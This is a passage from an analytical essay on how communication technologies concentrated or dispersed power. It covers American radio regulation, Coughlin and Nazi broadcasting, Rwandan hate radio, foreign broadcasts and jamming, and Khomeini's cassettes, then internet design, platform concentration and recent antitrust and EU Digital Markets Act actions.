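I doubt that property rights would have kept the networks small. Stations would have saved just as much by sharing programs, and NBC could have bought stations instead of signing them as affiliates. Rural listeners might have had worse service. Jackson (2023), in *Dispelling Revisionist Myths Regarding Spectrum Property Rights in the 1920s*, concludes from the radio conditions and equipment of the time that a market would have produced more service in cities and much less in the countryside. A farm family could hear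 a distant city station at night only if other stations stayed off its frequency. However, a rule of first use would have given the college stations rights they could sell, whereas under the Commission they could lose their hours without compensation.

McChesney blames commercial lobbying for the defeat of nonprofit radio. Three commissioners with close ties to the industry drew up General Order 40 in unpublicized meetings with commercial broadcasters and engineers, many of them employed by those broadcasters. Educators, labor unions and the American Civil Liberties Union then campaigned to change the system. In 1934 two senators proposed reserving a quarter of all channels for nonprofit stations, but the Senate rejected the proposal 42 to 23. The industry also offered educators free airtime as a substitute for their own stations. According to Current's *Tuning out education*, a CBS vice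 president told educators in 1930 that they could have the airtime once they learned to hold an audience.

But college radio was in trouble before the Commission existed. By McChesney's own figures, the number of college stations fell from the hundreds in the mid-1920s to about 100 in 1927, the year before General Order 40. According to official figures reprinted in Education by Radio, the Commission licensed 95 educational institutions between February 1927 and January 1932. Of these, 44 still had stations and 23 had signed theirs over to someone else. The Commission called these transfers voluntary, but a college left with two hours of airtime a day might well have felt forced to give up its station. A Commission survey in Broadcasters' News (1932) found that educational stations left about 37% of their allotted capacity unused, compared with about 7% for one group of CBS stations. Lack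 of money probably explains much of this, and the Commission's own rulings had made money harder to raise.

Britain and Canada had the same limited range of radio frequencies but chose noncommercial systems, so scarcity did not force Americans to accept NBC and CBS. Britain's system was even more concentrated, though, with the BBC as its single national broadcaster. The economics of sharing programs favored large organizations in both Britain and the United States, and politics decided who would run them and whether small stations survived alongside them. The legal scholar Tim Wu uses American radio as an example of a medium that begins open and then closes. The power to address a national audience passed from hundreds of independent stations to two companies and their advertisers.

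### Radio ownership and New Deal relief

Listeners had little say over what the networks broadcast, but radio still seems to have given them more power as voters. A politician gains few votes by helping people who never hear about it. In the early 1920s many farmers had no daily newspaper, so promising them help might have won few votes. Ten years later a governor could make that promise over the radio and use it again to claim credit for the help.

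*Radio's Impact on New Deal Spending* (Strömberg, 1999) tested this on a large relief program that distributed $3.6 billion between 1933 and 1935. Governors divided the money among the counties in their states. Radio ownership ranged from 5% of households in Mississippi to 63% in New Jersey. Strömberg compared about 3,000 counties, adjusting for income, wealth, unemployment, race, education and other traits. Counties with one standard deviation more radio ownership received 11% more relief per person.

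Each additional percentage point of households with a radio increased relief spending by about 0.62%, so a county with 40% ownership would get about 6% more than a similar county with 30%. Strömberg attributes 0.55 of the 0.62 to better-informed voters who could reward or punish a governor, and the other 0.07 to higher turnout where more people had radios.

Differences in wealth are unlikely to explain why counties with more radios received more relief, because richer counties received less, and the estimated effect of radio became more statistically significant when Strömberg adjusted for income and wealth. Consistent with an effect of radio, each extra percentage point of illiteracy was associated with about 2% less relief. Counties with many radios may still have had other advantages that the census did not record, such as better connections or better local organizers. *Radio's Impact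 on Public Spending* (Strömberg, 2004), the published version of the study, also reports a large effect.

These listeners gained mostly at the expense of people without radios. In Strömberg's model, a governor divides a fixed sum among counties, so more money for one means less for others. The results show that an audience can become harder for politicians to ignore even when a few companies control transmission, but they do not show that voters as a whole gained power over governors.

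### Father Coughlin and the 1936 election

The same audiences gave great influence to anyone who could reach them. President Franklin Roosevelt spoke to the country in his "fireside chats". Pedemonte (2020) found in *Fireside Chats* that spending on durable goods rose in cities where more people could hear his 1935 talk about new social policies. Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit and one of Roosevelt's fiercest critics, used his broadcasts to mix attacks on bankers with sympathy for fascism and, increasingly, hatred of Jews. CBS began carrying him nationally in 1930 and dropped him a year later when he refused to tone down his attacks. He then bought time on individual stations. By 1936 he was on 33 of them, and he reached about 30 million people a week.

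Coughlin supported Roosevelt in 1932 and 1933 but turned against him by 1936. Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, measured how this affected Roosevelt's vote. Coughlin's stations were mostly in northern cities with many Catholics, so a simple comparison of places with and without his program would mislead. Wang instead calculated how strong the signal was in each county and how strong it would have been if the land were flat. Two counties at the same distance from a transmitter can get different reception because a hill blocks the signal to one of them. These differences in reception due to terrain are close to random, and they had no clear relationship to how counties had voted between 1920 and 1932.

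Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote was about 2.4 percentage points lower where the signal was one standard deviation stronger. Most of the lost votes went to the Republicans. The effect was larger in counties with more Catholics. Exposure to network stations that did not carry Coughlin had no such effect, which suggests that his program, rather than radio in general, was the cause. Signal strength was still related to unemployment and the share of elderly people, so Wang had to adjust for both.

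In *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (American Economic Association, 2021), Wang estimates that Coughlin persuaded about 28% of his listeners to vote against Roosevelt, compared with 11% in an earlier study of Fox News. I put less weight on this figure than on the 2.4 points, because there are no county-level records of who listened. Roosevelt still won 46 of the 48 states. But cities with stronger reception in the late 1930s were about 9 percentage points more likely to have a branch of the pro-Nazi German-American Bund, and Roosevelt's vote remained lower in the exposed counties in 1940 and 1944.

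CBS could not silence Coughlin in 1931, because independent stations would still sell him time. In 1939 the broadcasters' trade association adopted a code that kept controversial subjects out of paid programs. Almost every station then refused to sell him time, and by 1940 he was off the air. American broadcasters had to agree among themselves to silence him, whereas a dictator who ran the stations could have ordered it.

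## Radio under government control, and the foreign broadcasts and cassettes that got round it

A radio station sends one program to everyone in range, and none of them can answer on the air. Reaching a million listeners costs the station no more than reaching a thousand, because listeners buy their own sets. A government had to watch dozens of shops to silence the printers of a large city, but a national radio service in the 1930s might depend on only ten or twenty powerful transmitters, each with a tall mast and a heavy demand for electricity. A rebel could build a small transmitter, but the police could find him by tracing its signal.

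All this favors whoever holds the transmitters, and it makes them worth seizing. In July 1934 Austrian Nazis stormed the radio studio in Vienna and announced that the chancellor had resigned, when in fact other members of the plot had shot him. The coup still failed, because the army and most of the police stayed loyal. Radio is also little help in monitoring people. Telegraph clerks read every message they sent, but a broadcaster cannot tell whether listeners believe him or have switched off.

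### Germany before and after January 1933

Germany's radio network worked against the Nazis for about three years and then for them, with the same transmitters and many of the same listeners. The state postal company and private investors set up nine regional stations in 1923 and 1924, and a 1926 regulation kept politics off the air. In 1929 the Nazis and other right-wing parties forced a referendum against paying reparations for the First World War. The government of the Weimar Republic, the democracy founded in 1919, used the radio to campaign against these parties. It then broadcast more and more political talks, nearly all favorable to itself. During the November 1932 election campaign, the chancellor and other members of the government spoke on the radio 17 times, while the Nazis did not speak on it at all.

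Adolf Hitler became chancellor on January 30, 1933, five weeks before another election. He spoke on the radio 16 times before the vote, and Nazi officials made 28 appearances in all, compared with four in the previous ten years.

Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2013), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used these reversals to measure radio's effect on the Nazi vote. They calculated signal strength in each of 958 districts at each election from the position and power of the transmitters and the terrain in between. Because the network was growing, they could follow the same district as its reception improved, which removes the effect of fixed differences between, say, Catholic and Protestant areas. They also had radio subscription figures for 1931 to 1933.

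While the Weimar government controlled radio programs, the Nazis gained fewer votes where people could hear the broadcasts. Adena and colleagues estimate that the party would have won 22.3% in September 1930 without radio, instead of 18.2%. By March 1933 the effect had reversed. The Nazis won 43.9%, compared with an estimate of about 41.0% without radio. Radio had no such effect on outcomes before stations carried political news, so the earlier gap probably did not arise just because districts with good reception were already less friendly to the Nazis.

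The 1933 estimate is the less reliable of the two. In those five weeks the Nazis also took over the police, arrested Communist leaders and attacked Social Democratic meetings. If the violence was worse in the towns with good reception, some of its effect on the vote would look like an effect of radio.

Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, boasted in August 1933 that the Nazis could not have taken power without the radio. But Hitler became chancellor through a deal among conservative politicians, after three years in which radio had worked against him. Radio may have mattered more to what he did next. In the March 1933 election, his coalition partner won 8%, which gave the two parties a narrow majority. If the Nazis had won 2.9 points less and their partner's share had stayed the same, the two parties would have had about 49%. Even so, the law that let Hitler rule without parliament needed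 two-thirds of the votes, which he got by keeping the Communists out and winning over the Catholic Centre Party.

Hitler's opponents had also made the radio easier to take over. In the second half of 1932, Chancellor Franz von Papen's government centralized the regional stations under the Interior Ministry and ordered all of them to carry a daily "Government Hour". Hitler inherited this arrangement a few months later. The Weimar governments had used government control of radio to keep extremists off the air, but this protected the republic only until extremists took office.

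The Nazis then worked to enlarge the audience. In August 1933 German manufacturers began selling a standard set, the *Volksempfänger* or people's receiver, at a government-fixed price of 76 marks. That was much cheaper than most radios, though still about 76 hours' pay for a skilled worker. The government also exempted more groups from the monthly licence fee of 2 marks. A third of German households had a radio in 1934 and almost two-thirds in 1938, but the cheap sets did not make broadcasting any cheaper. The party appointed "wireless wardens" in towns and villages, who organized group listening and reported people who tuned in to foreign stations.

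The effect of radio under the Nazis depended on local history. Adena and colleagues looked at two signs that ordinary Germans were helping to persecute Jews: deportations before 1942, which mostly followed denunciations, and anti-Semitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. On average, both were more common in cities with better radio reception. The effect was largest in places where people had massacred Jews during the Black Death of 1348–1350, or had voted heavily for the extreme nationalists in 1924. Where a sizable Jewish community had lived without such attacks, stronger reception went with fewer deportations and fewer letters.

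Propaganda can work by changing people's minds, or by telling those who already hate their neighbors that nobody will punish them. That reassurance would have had little effect in a tolerant town, but it would not have made the town more tolerant. Adena and colleagues therefore conclude that the broadcasts must have persuaded some listeners and repelled others. A six-hundred-year-old massacre is a crude measure of what people thought in 1935, although the 1924 votes give it some support. By then the regime no longer needed to win elections, so the backlash did it little harm.

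### Hate radio in Rwanda

In Rwanda, extremists used a radio station to call for mass murder. The country had a Hutu majority and a Tutsi minority of about 10%, and since 1990 its Hutu-led government had been at war with Tutsi rebels. In 1993, Hutu hard-liners founded Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), an officially private station that became popular with music, gossip and phone-in shows. After the president's assassination in April 1994, extremists took over the government and began to exterminate the Tutsi. RTLM called the Tutsi cockroaches, urged Hutus to kill them and sometimes broadcast where to find particular victims. The killers murdered at least 500,000 people before the rebels won the war in July.

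In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) tried to estimate how many of the killers in Rwanda would have stayed at home without the broadcasts. He used the country's hills, much as Wang used terrain to study Father Coughlin. He calculated what share of each village's land had reception and compared villages within the same commune, a local district of about a dozen villages, adjusting for altitude, ruggedness and distance from the transmitter. The remaining differences in reception came mostly from whether a hill happened to block the signal. He measured participation by counting the people whom local courts later prosecuted for violence in 1,065 villages. Nationally there were about 77,000 cases against organizers and militia members and 432,000 against other civilians.

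He estimated that each village's prosecutions were proportional to about e^(0.5r), where r is the share of its land with reception. Going from no reception to full reception would raise participation by about 65%, since e^0.5 is 1.65. Few villages differed by that much. The average village had reception on 19% of its land, with a standard deviation of 23 points. A difference of one standard deviation is more typical, and would raise participation by about 12%, since e^(0.5 × 0.23) is 1.12. The effect seems to have been larger where fewer people could read.

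Militia violence also rose when villages within 10 kilometers had better reception. Yanagizawa-Drott thinks the broadcasts won over a few local leaders, who then recruited face to face in nearby villages. He estimates that RTLM drew 6,000 people into the militias in villages that could hear it and another 16,000 through its influence on neighboring villages. With civilians outside the militias included, the estimated total is about 51,000 people, or 10% of all those prosecuted.

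Straus, in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, doubts that the radio station RTLM started Rwanda's genocide or led most participants to join. The killing took place across the country, but the station's signal probably didn't reach all of it. The violence began on different dates in different regions, and Straus found that none of four plausible maps of RTLM's range matched those dates well. The international court that convicted the station's founders listed about ten cases in which attacks followed a broadcast that named people or places. Straus concludes that the station had a "marginal but real impact", mainly by helping hard-liners coordinate and by linking the violence to people in authority.

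Both findings could be right, because Straus asks where the killing began and Yanagizawa-Drott asks how many more people joined in. A station could have no effect on where the killing began and still account for a tenth of the participation. The two do disagree about some basic facts, however. A technician told the court that RTLM's transmitter on Mount Muhe, in the west, was weaker than the 100-watt one in the capital, Kigali. Yanagizawa-Drott used data from a government agency that listed it at 1,000 watts. If the technician was right, the reception map behind his estimates is wrong for a large part of the country.

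Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that reception is not the same as listening. Rwandans often listened in groups at spots where the signal was good, and many farmed on hillsides above the valleys where it was bad. One militiaman spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then came down and told people what he had heard. Danning was working for FIRE, an American free-speech organization with an interest in the answer, since people often cite Rwanda as proof that hate speech causes violence. His evidence about listening is still a good reason to distrust the figure of 51,000, which assumes that RTLM affected villages without a signal only through their neighbors. But it doesn't explain why villages with better reception had more killers. If people in badly covered villages heard RTLM anyway, comparing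 villages by reception would usually make its effect look too small.

Danning also found that the statistical model predicted the violence in a village almost equally well with and without radio reception. FIRE's *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that 'hate speech' causes violence* goes too far in concluding from this that reception is unlikely to have caused violence. Suppose that otherwise similar villages often differ by a factor of two in the number of killers, for reasons nobody recorded. A cause that typically changes the number by 12% would barely improve the model's predictions, but it could account for tens of thousands of people across a whole country.

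Yanagizawa-Drott had anticipated the objections that radio in general made people violent, or made survivors quicker to go to court. The government's Radio Rwanda broadcast much milder propaganda than RTLM, and after the war it became the new government's main outlet. If either objection were right, reception of Radio Rwanda should have had a similar effect, but he found no significant one. He also used a household survey from 1999 and 2000 that did not depend on the courts. Mothers in villages with better RTLM reception had lost more children, mostly sons, but only if the family had lived there during the genocide.

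The broadcasts probably brought more people into the killing. They account for an estimated 10% of participants, though the true share could easily be half or twice that. By this estimate, the other 90% would have joined in anyway. Hundreds of thousands of Rwandans took part, but this did not decentralize power, because the government wanted them to kill, and the militias and the army murdered thousands of Hutus who opposed it.

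### Foreign stations and jamming

A government can control every transmitter in its country and still not control what its people hear, because radio signals can bounce off the ionosphere, a layer of the upper atmosphere, and reach listeners far away. The BBC used such signals to broadcast to occupied Europe during the Second World War. Many Italians listened secretly, first under Benito Mussolini and then under the German army, which occupied northern and central Italy after the Italian government surrendered to the Allies in September 1943.

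*War of the Waves* (Gagliarducci, Onorato and colleagues, 2020) used sunspots as a natural experiment to measure the broadcasts' effect in Italy. Sunspots are dark patches that come and go with changes in the sun's radiation. These changes alter the ionosphere, so radio reception varied from month to month for reasons no one could control. The study found that better reception led to considerably more political violence by the resistance. The broadcasts helped resistance groups coordinate, but had no lasting effect on the population's willingness to oppose the regime.

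The ionosphere also affected other long-distance radio, including the sets that some partisan groups used to talk to Allied headquarters, so part of the BBC's apparent effect could be due to better contact with the Allies. That would still be evidence that radio from abroad helped the partisans, though through direct contact rather than public broadcasts.

Broadcasts are well suited to coordinating partisans, who already dislike the occupation and need practical information more than persuasion. A coded phrase in a public program from London can tell them when a parachute drop is coming, or that other groups will attack in the same week, without revealing where they are. But the enemy can listen too. In November 1944 Harold Alexander, the Allied commander in Italy, told the partisans by radio to stop large operations until spring. The Germans and Mussolini's forces learned from the broadcast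 that the partisans would get little help that winter, and stepped up their raids.

The partisans gained power at the expense of the occupiers, but the Allies decided what to broadcast. When the Allies changed their plans, the partisans could listen to the broadcasts but not reply on the air.

Foreign broadcasts have had different effects elsewhere. Danning's review of the research includes a study of Croatia, where villages with better reception of Serbian radio gave more support to extreme Croatian nationalists. As in the tolerant German towns, listeners hostile to the message moved further from it. Another study he cites found no link between access to West German television and protests in East Germany. Foreign broadcasts give people information their government would have withheld, but what they do with it depends on who they are and whether they can act together.

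Governments' usual technical defense against foreign broadcasts is jamming, which means transmitting noise on the same frequency. Germany and Italy jammed the BBC during the Second World War. Jamming never worked completely, so from September 1939 Germany could also imprison people for listening to foreign stations and execute them for spreading what they had heard.

The Soviet Union built the largest jamming system. It began jamming the Voice of America, the US government's station, in 1948 and kept jamming one foreign station or another, with some pauses, until 1988. A jammer in a city works well for a few dozen kilometers, because its signal travels along the ground and easily overpowers one from abroad. Farther out the jamming signal fades, and many Russians found they could hear foreign stations at their country cottages. Jamming the countryside required distant, high-power transmitters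 that bounced noise off the ionosphere, and their coverage varied with the hour and the season. Foreign stations could also add frequencies, which the government then had to jam as well.

Jamming was therefore expensive, and some broadcasts still got through. But it kept many people in cities, where a protest would have been most dangerous to the government, from hearing foreign stations clearly. The Soviet government also adjusted jamming to events, resuming it in August 1968, when its troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and in 1980, when Polish workers went on strike. Governments can now do something roughly similar by cutting off the internet.

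### Khomeini's cassettes

Cassettes, unlike radio broadcasts, can't be jammed. Philips introduced the compact cassette in 1963, and by the 1970s ordinary families in much of the world owned recorders. With two recorders, anyone could copy a tape for little more than the price of a blank. If everyone who has a tape makes one copy a day, a single tape becomes 1,024 in ten days, and the police must find all of them to suppress the recording. The first copy of a tape also cost almost nothing to make, whereas a printer had to recover the cost of setting type before copies became cheap.

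Ruhollah Khomeini, a senior Shi'a cleric, was the most famous person to use this method. Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, the shah of Iran, expelled him in 1964 for attacking the government, and Khomeini spent most of the next fourteen years in Najaf, a holy city in Iraq. During that time the shah built up a state radio and television service that reached most of the country. Khomeini had no access to it, and fewer than half of Iranians over the age of six could read.

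Annabelle Sreberny-Mohammadi and Ali Mohammadi, who lived in Iran during the revolution, give the standard account of Khomeini's tapes in *Small Media, Big Revolution* (1994). Pilgrims and students carried recordings of his sermons home from Najaf. In October 1978 he moved to a village near Paris, which was farther from Iran but had much better telephones. His aides could play a statement down the line to helpers in Tehran, who recorded it, made copies and typed it out for photocopying. The tapes and leaflets then passed through mosques, religious schools and the bazaars, whose merchants had long given money to the clergy. A preacher who had heard the tape could repeat its message to a congregation, including people who owned no recorder.

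Sreberny-Mohammadi and Mohammadi stress that the tapes depended on this older network. Listeners already knew the form of the sermon and respected the speaker, and they often listened in groups, where they could see that others agreed. Mosques were also harder to shut than a newspaper or a party office. Shi'a Muslims hold a ceremony forty days after a death, and in early 1978 the ceremonies for protesters killed in one city became new protests in others. When the police killed more people, more ceremonies followed forty days later.

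The shah's secular opponents used cassettes too. In October 1977 thousands of people came to ten evenings of readings by dissident writers at the German cultural institute in Tehran, and recordings circulated afterwards. Copying tapes was as cheap for the writers as for Khomeini, but they did not have a preacher in every neighborhood to pass them on. This suggests that the network of mosques mattered more than the cassettes themselves. But according to the sociologist Charles Kurzman, many senior clerics were cautious in 1977, and Khomeini's followers had to win the network over before they could use it.

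The evidence here differs from the evidence on Germany and Italy because nobody knows how many tapes there were, and no one has found a chance factor, such as hills or sunspots, that gave some towns more of them than others. The revolution also had other powerful causes, including the shah's hesitation and strikes that cut off the government's oil income. Foreign radio helped as well. So many Iranians followed the protests on the BBC's Persian service that the shah's officials accused it of taking sides. The case that cassettes let Khomeini lead a movement from abroad is strong because we know how his words traveled, but we can only guess whether the shah would have survived without them.

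For about a year the tapes helped to spread power, as the shah's government lost some of its control over political speech to clerics, merchants and students who could copy or repeat a message without anyone's permission. Then, on February 11, 1979, the army declared itself neutral, and revolutionaries took over the radio and television headquarters in Tehran and announced their victory. Khomeini appointed one of his aides from Paris to run the service, which became the Voice and Vision of the Islamic Republic. That August the new government closed dozens of newspapers, and the constitution adopted in December made broadcasting a state monopoly. The secular groups that had marched against the shah soon had no more access to broadcasting than the shah had allowed them. Iranians went on copying tapes, now often of pop music that the new government had banned.

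### Who got the transmitters afterwards

In other countries too, the winners kept the broadcasting monopoly. In Rwanda the rebels took power in July 1994, and for years afterwards the government's Radio Rwanda was the country's only station. Its programs no longer called for murder, which matters far more than who owned it, but the ability to address the nation had passed from one government to the next. In Italy the parties that had led the resistance set up a democracy but kept a national broadcasting monopoly. Private stations had no legal right to broadcast until the constitutional court ruled in their favor in 1976, and at first they could broadcast only locally.

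West Germany was the exception. After 1945 the Soviet Union and the Communists it supported ran radio centrally in the east. In the west, the Americans, British and French had seen how Hitler used a network controlled by one ministry, so they divided broadcasting among regional public corporations, each with a supervisory board drawn from several parties, churches, unions and other groups. When Chancellor Konrad Adenauer tried to set up a national television channel controlled by the federal government, the constitutional court stopped him in 1961. The two Germanys had started with the same engineers, the same kind of equipment and listeners who had heard the same programs for twelve years. One-way broadcasting made it easy for a single authority to take control, but a law could still divide that control among many groups.

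## The internet: from open network to large platforms

Anyone connected to the internet can send as well as receive, unlike radio listeners. In the mid-1990s a student with a computer and a telephone line could publish to the whole network without a licence, a press or an editor's approval. People can still do this, but a few companies now run the services that most of them use to search, talk and buy.

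### Packets and protocols

A telephone call in the 1960s tied up a line between two people for as long as they talked. Packet switching, which Paul Baran in the United States and Donald Davies in Britain worked out separately in that decade, lets many messages share the same lines. The sender's computer cuts a message into small packets and labels each with its destination. Machines called routers read the label and pass the packet to a connected machine nearer the destination, or send it by another route if a line has failed. The receiving computer puts the packets in order and requests any that are missing.

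In 1983 ARPANET, a research network funded by the US military, adopted a common set of rules called TCP/IP. Any network that followed these rules could exchange packets of data with the others, whoever owned it and whatever equipment it used. Routers used a packet's destination but did not need to identify its contents, so the inventor of a new service only had to write software for the computers at each end. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web this way around 1990 at CERN, a physics laboratory in Geneva, without needing any telephone company's permission. In 1993 CERN gave up its rights to the software.

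### Open telephone lines and limited liability

The internet's open design would have meant little if telephone companies could have refused to carry its traffic, as AT&T refused to lease its best wires to RCA in the 1920s. In 1980 the FCC ruled that AT&T had to let competing data services use its lines on the same terms as its own. It later exempted those services from the per-minute charges that long-distance carriers paid. A newcomer could therefore become an internet provider with a rack of modems and some ordinary phone lines, and by the late 1990s several thousand American firms had done so. But from 2002 the FCC let cable companies, and from 2005 telephone companies, keep rivals off their broadband connections, and most of the small providers disappeared.

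The U.S. National Science Foundation funded the country's main long-distance network, or backbone, from the mid-1980s and limited it to research and education. Companies built their own backbones for commercial traffic, and the Foundation shut its network down in April 1995. Control over how people could use the backbone passed from one federal agency to several private carriers.

The law also protected hosts, the companies that store and display what other people write. In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Congress overrode that ruling with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Under the section, American courts may not treat a host as the publisher of its users' posts, even if the host removes some of them. There are exceptions for copyright and federal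 crimes.

Section 230 protected a hobbyist's forum as much as a large company, but Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* that it also helped a few firms grow very quickly. Facebook and YouTube could carry posts from millions of people without paying anyone to read them first, then sell advertising based on what those people did.

### Who could speak and who had readers

Section 230 was a small part of a telecommunications law that also made it a crime to show "indecent" material to minors online. The law infuriated John Perry Barlow, a songwriter and internet activist, whose *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996) told the world's governments that they had no sovereignty online. He did not foresee that the same law would help private companies gain so much control. The Supreme Court struck down the indecency rules in 1997, remarking that anyone with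 a phone line could now become a town crier.

In *The Wealth of Networks* (2006), the legal scholar Yochai Benkler made a more careful case for dispersed power. He argued that because publishing cost so little, people who were not trying to make money could do work that had belonged to media companies. His best example is from the 2004 presidential election. Sinclair Broadcasting, whose 62 television stations reached a quarter of American households, planned to make them show a film attacking the Democratic candidate, John Kerry. A reader emailed a popular political blog to suggest a boycott of the stations' local advertisers. Other blogs took up the idea, advertisers began to withdraw, and Sinclair dropped its plan to show the whole film.

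The political scientist Matthew Hindman examined how many of the new publishers had readers in *The Myth of Digital Democracy* (2009). According to Amin's review of the book, also titled *The myth of digital democracy*, his team took 12 lists of 200 political sites from search engines and used software to follow the links three steps outward. The software downloaded about 3 million pages, picked out the political ones and recorded which sites linked to which. Hindman also had data on site visits. Both links and visits went overwhelmingly to a few sites on each topic, and the most popular bloggers were mostly highly educated professionals.

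The links roughly followed a power law, in which the number of sites with k links is proportional to k^(−α). If every site follows such a law, the best-linked fraction p of sites gets this share of all links:

share = p^((α − 2)/(α − 1))

Benkler cites an estimate of 2.1 for the power-law exponent α on the web as a whole. At that value, the top 1% of sites would get 0.01^(0.1/1.1), or about 66%, of the links, and the bottom half would get about 6%. One cause of this concentration is that people link to pages they have already found, and they are more likely to find pages with many links. Search engines that rank pages partly by their links strengthen this tendency, which Hindman calls "Googlearchy".

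Benkler had already answered an earlier version of this criticism. He thought the web should be compared with television, where a few owners chose what everyone saw, rather than with a world in which everyone is heard, because no large democracy has ever been like that. He also cited studies of smaller groups of sites, such as those on one topic, in which a few sites still dominated but many ordinary ones had dozens of links. Others in such a group could read a little-known writer, and one of them might pass the writer's idea to a bigger site, as happened with the Sinclair boycott.

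Hindman and Benkler were measuring different things, and both were largely right about the early 2000s. Editors could no longer keep people from publishing, but most of the audience still went to a small group. The boycott, though, was a striking success, so it is weak evidence of how often an unknown writer's idea got that far. Benkler's argument also relied on readers following links between sites with many owners, so that no single owner could cut the paths between them. Once people began to get most of their reading from one company's feed, that company could cut those paths.

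### How concentration returned

Google had many rivals in the late 1990s, including AltaVista and Lycos, and first became dominant because it found more useful pages. Its success then gave it data that a newcomer could not get. Suppose one search in ten million is for a rare engine part. A search engine with a billion searches a day gets 100 of these and can use people's clicks to improve its results. A rival with 50 million a day gets five. Both get plenty of searches for the weather, so the larger engine's advantage is mainly in unusual searches. More users also attract more advertisers, whose money pays for better service and for agreements that bring in still more users.

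Social networks have a more direct network effect. If 100 friends on one service would all prefer another, but each wants to move only after 50 of the others have, nobody moves. Farrell and Newman give this as the reason Facebook kept its users even when rivals offered more privacy. Facebook also bought two services that people were joining, Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Google made more than 260 acquisitions between 2001 and 2020, according to *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026).

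Smartphones added a chokepoint between developers and users. Microsoft's software ran most personal computers, but anyone could put up a website without Microsoft's approval. When Apple opened its App Store in 2008, it required developers to submit each app for approval and took 30% of most sales. Google let people install apps from other sources on Android phones, but most used Google's own store.

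Cloud hosting lowered the cost of starting a company but made many companies depend on the same providers. Amazon began renting out computers in 2006, so a new business could pay by the hour instead of buying its own. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Apple and Google removed the social network Parler from their app stores and Amazon stopped hosting it. Parler was offline for about a month before it found another host. Accidents can also take services offline. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centers in Virginia interrupted hundreds of services, including Signal, an encrypted messenger owned by a nonprofit foundation.

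Keeping a site safe is also cheaper for a large firm. In 2016 attackers flooded the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with so much traffic that Akamai, which was protecting it for free, asked him to leave. Other firms quoted him $150,000 or more a year for similar protection. Google eventually protected the site through a free service for journalists. Moderation also favors large firms, because software that recognizes spam or child abuse images costs a lot to develop but little to run on each additional post. Facebook reported in 2021 that 40,000 people were working on safety and security, more than most of its competitors employed in total.

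The best recent figures come from a US court and from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which can demand sales data from companies.

| Market | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General search, United States, 2020 | Google 89% of searches (95% on phones) | Federal court, 2024 |
| General search, Britain | Google more than 90% | CMA, 2025 |
| Mobile operating systems, Britain | Apple and Google together 90–100% | CMA, 2025 |
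| Cloud infrastructure, Britain | Amazon and Microsoft 30–40% each, Google 5–10% | CMA, 2025 |

The American search market has a Herfindahl index of about 0.8, twice that of nighttime radio power in 1938. The cloud market is much less concentrated, but a company can take months or years to move a large system from one provider to another. Even a provider with a third of the market therefore has considerable power over its existing customers.

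### Antitrust cases and the Digital Markets Act

In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. Google paid phone makers, carriers and browser companies to make it the default search engine, including an estimated $20 billion to Apple in 2022. Most people never change the default, so rivals had trouble getting enough searches to improve.

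A year later Mehta banned exclusive deals and ordered Google to share some of its data with competitors. He refused to make it sell its Chrome browser or stop the payments, partly because he thought AI companies had begun to threaten its position. Vaheesan, whose institute filed briefs against Google, thinks this left the company with the means it had used to break the law. It seems odd to let a monopolist keep buying the advantage that kept its rivals small. But a ban on the payments would also have taken money from smaller browser makers, such as Mozilla, that compete with Google and depend on that income.

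Both sides have appealed. Antitrust enforcers want the appeals court to keep Mehta's finding and ban the payments, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the court to reverse the finding. The two sides jointly requested a hearing as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

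In a second case, a Virginia judge found in 2025 that Google had required news sites and other publishers to use its tool for managing ad space if they wanted access to its advertising exchange. In September 2026 she declined to break up Google's ad technology business and instead imposed rules on its conduct. Law360 notes in *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* that US agencies have now failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies.

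The European Union's Digital Markets Act sets rules in advance for "gatekeepers", without requiring a court to find first that a company has broken the law. Gatekeepers are companies above certain thresholds, including 45 million monthly users in the EU for a service such as an app store. The European Commission has named seven: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta (Facebook's parent) and Microsoft. Since March 2024 most of them have had to follow rules such as allowing rival app stores and not ranking their own products above competitors'. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide sales.

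The first fines, in April 2025, were much smaller. The Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting what app developers could tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, and Meta €200 million for making users either accept personalized advertising or pay for a subscription. Both companies challenged the fines in court. In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should also fall under the Act. The same month, Meta announced that Europeans on WhatsApp would be able to exchange messages with users of two small rival services. In principle, this reduces WhatsApp's network effect, but people still need a reason to try an unfamiliar service.

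### What governments can do with the hubs

Concentration on the internet also benefits governments, especially the American government. Farrell and Newman argue that networks tend to develop hubs, points that many connections pass through, because businesses find them efficient. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, after a prison design in which one guard can see every cell. The state may also be able to cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Britain had similar advantages before the First World War because it was at the center of the telegraph cable network.

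Their clearest example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that banks set up in the 1970s to send one another payment instructions. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury secretly ordered SWIFT to hand over records. SWIFT kept a copy of its data in Virginia, which made this easier. In 2012 the EU, under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks. Nobody had designed SWIFT to be used in these ways, but by then banks had no good substitute for it.

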